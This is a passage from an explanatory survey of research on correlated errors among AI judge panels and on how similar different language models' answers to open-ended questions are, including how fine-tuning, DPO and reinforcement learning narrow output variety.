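*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only about 1.4. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another. Pairs of a leading model and a small open one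 had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

Wrong reference labels could explain part of the high correlation. If three judges made unrelated mistakes on 5% of comparisons and 4% of the labels were wrong, each judge would appear 91% accurate and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation among their ten open judges. But those judges were wrong 37% of the time, so this is weak evidence about judges that disagree with only 8% of the labels.

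Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a stronger reference, the majority view of 100 people on each item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Shared difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. Dividing the items more finely, into ten levels of difficulty, raised this to 13.5%.

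In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper attributes this to correlated errors and reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But weaker models can outvote the best one even if their errors are independent, so a low vote score alone doesn't show that models share errors. The 98.4% isn't impressive either if the questions had four options, because 15 random guessers would then include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

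### Hiring

If employers use models that make similar judgements, they may all reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted various jobs, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so their rejections weren't necessarily all unfair.

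The effects changed when each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. When all firms used the same model, they were less likely to hire the applicants whom people had rated highest. But the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the same few people received several offers and could choose among them. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. These models' judgements were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the similarity.

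## Why models give the same answers to open questions (from 2025)

Different chatbots often give much the same answer even when asked for something with no single right answer, such as a metaphor, a motto or a gift idea. Researchers disagree about how strong this similarity is and which stage of training causes it.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known study is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 as a test. They drew 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, and described 25 of the models in detail. The models chose their words at random from among the more likely ones, so the answers could have varied widely.

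The team turned each answer into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's 50 answers was above 0.8. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

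Some answers overlapped word for word. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". In the most famous example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. The 1,250 answers, plotted in two dimensions, formed two main groups, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

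### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each answer's vector has length 1 and consists of two parts at right angles, one that depends only on the request and one that depends on the idea. If the first part makes up 70% of the squared length, the similarity of two answers to the same request is

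0.7 + 0.3c

where c is the similarity of their ideas. Two completely unrelated ideas then score 0.7, and a pair reaches 0.8 when c is only 0.33.

Real answers show a similar pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues searched answers from 43 of the original models for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. They used two methods to find these pairs: clustering the vectors, and having Claude Fable 5 label each answer's main idea. The median similarity of the pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average that Jiang and colleagues reported between two models. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

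In the original study, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, which is two to three times as many. So much, but not all, of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. The ratio is rough because the 61% test used a different sampling method and more models and requests.

One metaphor for time, the river, was dominant, rather than two as originally described. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, sometimes alongside other comparisons. In 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% did, and only 3.3% used weaving. This correction hardly makes the models look more varied. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so answers to open questions are usually less alike than these figures suggest.

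Neither study compared the models' answers with people's, and people have also described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a vegetable and so on in one word, with 96 such prompts and usually eight attempts at each. He compared the answers without embeddings, counting two as the same only if they were the same word, apart from plurals and spelling variants.

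"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When Parikh let the models pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". "Oak" was just as dominant when models could answer at any length, so the one-word rule didn't cause the repetition, at least for trees.

To measure how conventional each model is, Parikh calculated the surprisal of its answers, using everyone else's answers as the reference:

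surprisal = −log₂ [(times other models gave the answer + 1) / (total answers from other models + V)]

V is the number of different answers that the models gave. The 1 and the V keep the result finite for an answer that no other model gave. Suppose that the other 104 models gave 832 answers when asked to name a tree, of which 790 were "oak" and 20 were "maple", and that V is 10. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/842), or 0.09 bits, and "maple" scores 5.3 bits. "Baobab", if no other model named it, scores 9.7 bits. A model that says "oak" seven times and "maple" once averages 0.74 bits.

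A model's final score is the average over all its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30. A high score doesn't necessarily indicate creativity. Some of Phi-4's unusual answers were valid, but others were mistakes, such as giving "barometer" as a kind of weather.

Unlike the embedding studies, the census has a human comparison. Psychologists had earlier asked American students to list examples of various categories, and Parikh used the first example each student gave. The models were more concentrated than the students in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the models' favourite took 69% of their answers, while the students' favourite took 36% of theirs. Some individual answers show the gap, along with two exceptions:

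| Category | Answer | Models | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | Oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit | Orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Occupation | Doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the students were listing as many examples as they could, around 2004, and were a narrow group who mostly named their own country. The 105 models also include many that are closely related, such as 16 versions of GPT. Even so, a gap of 95% to 31% is too large to dismiss. Two random answers from the models will both be "oak" 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the students.

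When a model doesn't give the most common answer, it usually gives the same second choice as other models. Among answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were "mustard". Asking for something unusual adds only a little variety. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian" and three fruits made up 84%. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar with metaphors. Telling a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés made its answers much more varied by embedding measures and reduced the share of the most common idea, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

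### Why word frequency isn't enough

Models don't seem to simply choose the most common word in their training text. Parikh tested this with a list of word frequencies drawn from several corpora and found that the models' favourite was the most frequent candidate in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models gave it in just 4 of 828 answers when asked for a vegetable. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models gave when they could pick any word. If models had chosen among the candidates in proportion to frequency, their favourites would have averaged 12% of the answers, but they averaged 63%.

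This rules out only a crude version of the pretraining explanation. Pretraining teaches a model which word comes next in a given context, not which word is most common overall. People may write "potato" mostly in recipes and still choose "carrot" when they need an example of a vegetable. To test that, researchers would have to count how often each vegetable is given as an example in the corpus, not just how often it is mentioned.

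Even those counts might not explain why models give one answer nearly every time. If a model matched text in which 31% of writers named an oak, it would say "oak" 31% of the time. Either the answers in the text are more skewed than the students' were, or something after pretraining exaggerates the preference.

### Whether fine-tuning creates the favourites

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the preferences are already in the base model and that supervised fine-tuning reveals them. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the format "[topic] is a [something]", but none covered the five test topics or used the comparisons the team expected. The model still developed clear favourites for four of the five topics, such as a river for time.

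Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was only 1% to 12%. The model didn't start using food metaphors, such as "time is a sandwich", and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

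In this experiment, fine-tuning needed far fewer examples to amplify a preference the model already had than to introduce a new one. The model did adopt the food metaphor for time when the data contained five to seven copies of it, so the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong. Those copies made up only about 0.5% to 0.7% of this small dataset. Developers use far larger datasets, in which an idea could easily appear thousands of times.

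The base models provide more direct evidence. Three of them gave varied answers when asked to complete a metaphor. But when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, although different organisations had trained them.

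Recent web pages contain a lot of chatbot writing, so a base model given a chatbot's usual opening may continue with a chatbot's usual metaphor. In that case, the base model does have the preference, but it may have picked it up from the output of someone else's fine-tuned model. Repeating the test on a base model trained only on text from before 2022 would help show whether the preference appears without chatbot writing in the training data.

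Parikh's results mostly support Fortier and colleagues. He took about six of the most popular answers in each category and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. The models ranked the census favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For the largest OLMo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning. However, the favourite rose from 23% of that model's answers to 54%, partly because the model learned to answer the question at all.

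Training can make a model much more predictable without changing how its answers rank. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 30% of its answers, to a thief in 20%, and to five other things in 10% each. If training in effect cubes these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the river rises to 67.5%, the thief stays at 20%, and the others fall to 2.5% each.

"Serendipity" fits this account less well. The OLMo 3 base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. The word was rare in the fine-tuning data, appearing in 395 of 2.15 million examples, but an imaginary random-word tool in those examples returned it more often than any other word. Some favourites may therefore come from fine-tuning.

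### How later stages narrow the answers

Developers often follow fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied a model's repeated answers were after each stage, using three versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average change over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

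| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from answers by just two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much variety at once. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model but then trained on answers from more sources. It regained some variety, but DPO removed much of it again. Which stage reduces variety the most therefore depends on the data. RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, lost little variety, but it was no better than the base model at writing stories. Judges preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

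Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, where losing it is not a problem. On tasks with verifiable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. It was 83% on a test of following precise instructions but only 38% on a programming test.

The previous study looked at how much each model repeats itself, and a model can repeat itself without becoming more like other models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3, another open model. The distance between their answers (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.252 after fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, so DPO reduced the distance by about a third.

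That is a larger effect than the other studies suggest. Fortier and colleagues used some of the same models and found that each model's answers were already very similar to one another after fine-tuning and became only modestly more so later. In Parikh's census, DPO moved OLMo 3 slightly towards the other models' favourite answers and Tülu 3 slightly away from them. The length of the answers may explain part of the difference. If a model already gives "oak" as its one-word answer nearly every time, further training can't make its answers much more alike, but long answers can also become more similar in which points they make and how they develop them.

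One possible reason for the later narrowing is that automatic judges can give higher scores to answers that people don't prefer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Automatic scores matched the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality. Reinforcement learning can amplify a small bias of this kind. Under the formula given earlier, with β = 1/6, if a judge scores one of two equally likely metaphors 0.5 points higher, training multiplies the odds of that metaphor by e³, or about 20, so the model produces it about 95% of the time.

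Post-training can also make a model less conventional. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but their surprisal scores in the census were 1.61 and 3.23 bits. v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7. Pretraining may supply the candidate answers, but later choices affect how strongly a model favours one of them.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

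In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) at Duke University looked for a trend over three years. They tested 69 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, one of which gave no usable answers. They used Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests and a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of ten everyday objects. They divided the models into nine groups by release date and measured the embedding distance between models from different providers in the same group.

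On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and the trend was downward every time, so a few unusual models are unlikely to have caused it. But each model answered each prompt only once, and the earliest groups contained few models. The team also embedded each list of uses as a whole. If newer models write longer lists, the lists could overlap more even if the individual ideas are no more alike. The team couldn't tell whether any real convergence came from shared data, similar training or distillation between developers.

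Qiu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from 15 open models, one from each of five families in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They collected at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 requests and compared them on 25 measures. A model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. These are some of the changes in the distance between models from 2024 to 2026:

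| What the measure compares | Change in distance |
| --- | --- |
| Meaning of the whole answer (embedding) | −10.0% |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| Whether the answer uses lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

Embedding distance, the measure the two studies share, fell in both, but the studies differ in what they count as similarity. Suppose two models give advice on starting a garden, and both cover soil, water and light. One recommends raised beds and tomatoes, and the other recommends compost and herbs. The embeddings of the whole answers will be close because the subject is the same. The sentence-by-sentence measure compares each sentence with its closest match in the other answer, so it will detect the difference in advice.

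People's judgements suggest that the sentence measure is better than whole-answer embeddings. Eight annotators rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the sentence measure and 0.42 with the embeddings. The embeddings were almost unrelated to how similar people thought the answers were in form.

But "14 of 21" is also a poor summary, because it gives a chatbot's habit of ending with an offer of more help as much weight as the meaning of its answer. Models could close their answers in different ways and still recommend the same things. The 9.6% increase in the sentence measure is the best evidence that the content of the answers has become less alike, and it comes from only five families of mostly small models.

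The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of measure. Among 18 recent models, Qiu and colleagues found an average embedding distance of 0.101 between answers from the same model, 0.176 between answers from different models, and 0.895 between random answers, mostly to different requests. They combined these into a score that is 1 if different models are as close as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random answers:

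(0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91

The same numbers show that answers from different models are 74% further apart than answers from one model, although the score makes the models look almost interchangeable. The score is high mainly because it uses random answers as the comparison, and those are very far apart. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised the same easy comparison.

The census avoids these problems but shows no general trend either. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common favourites over successive releases, while several recent Claude models moved away from them. Across six developers, newer models were slightly more conventional, but the relationship was no longer significant once Parikh compared models of similar size.
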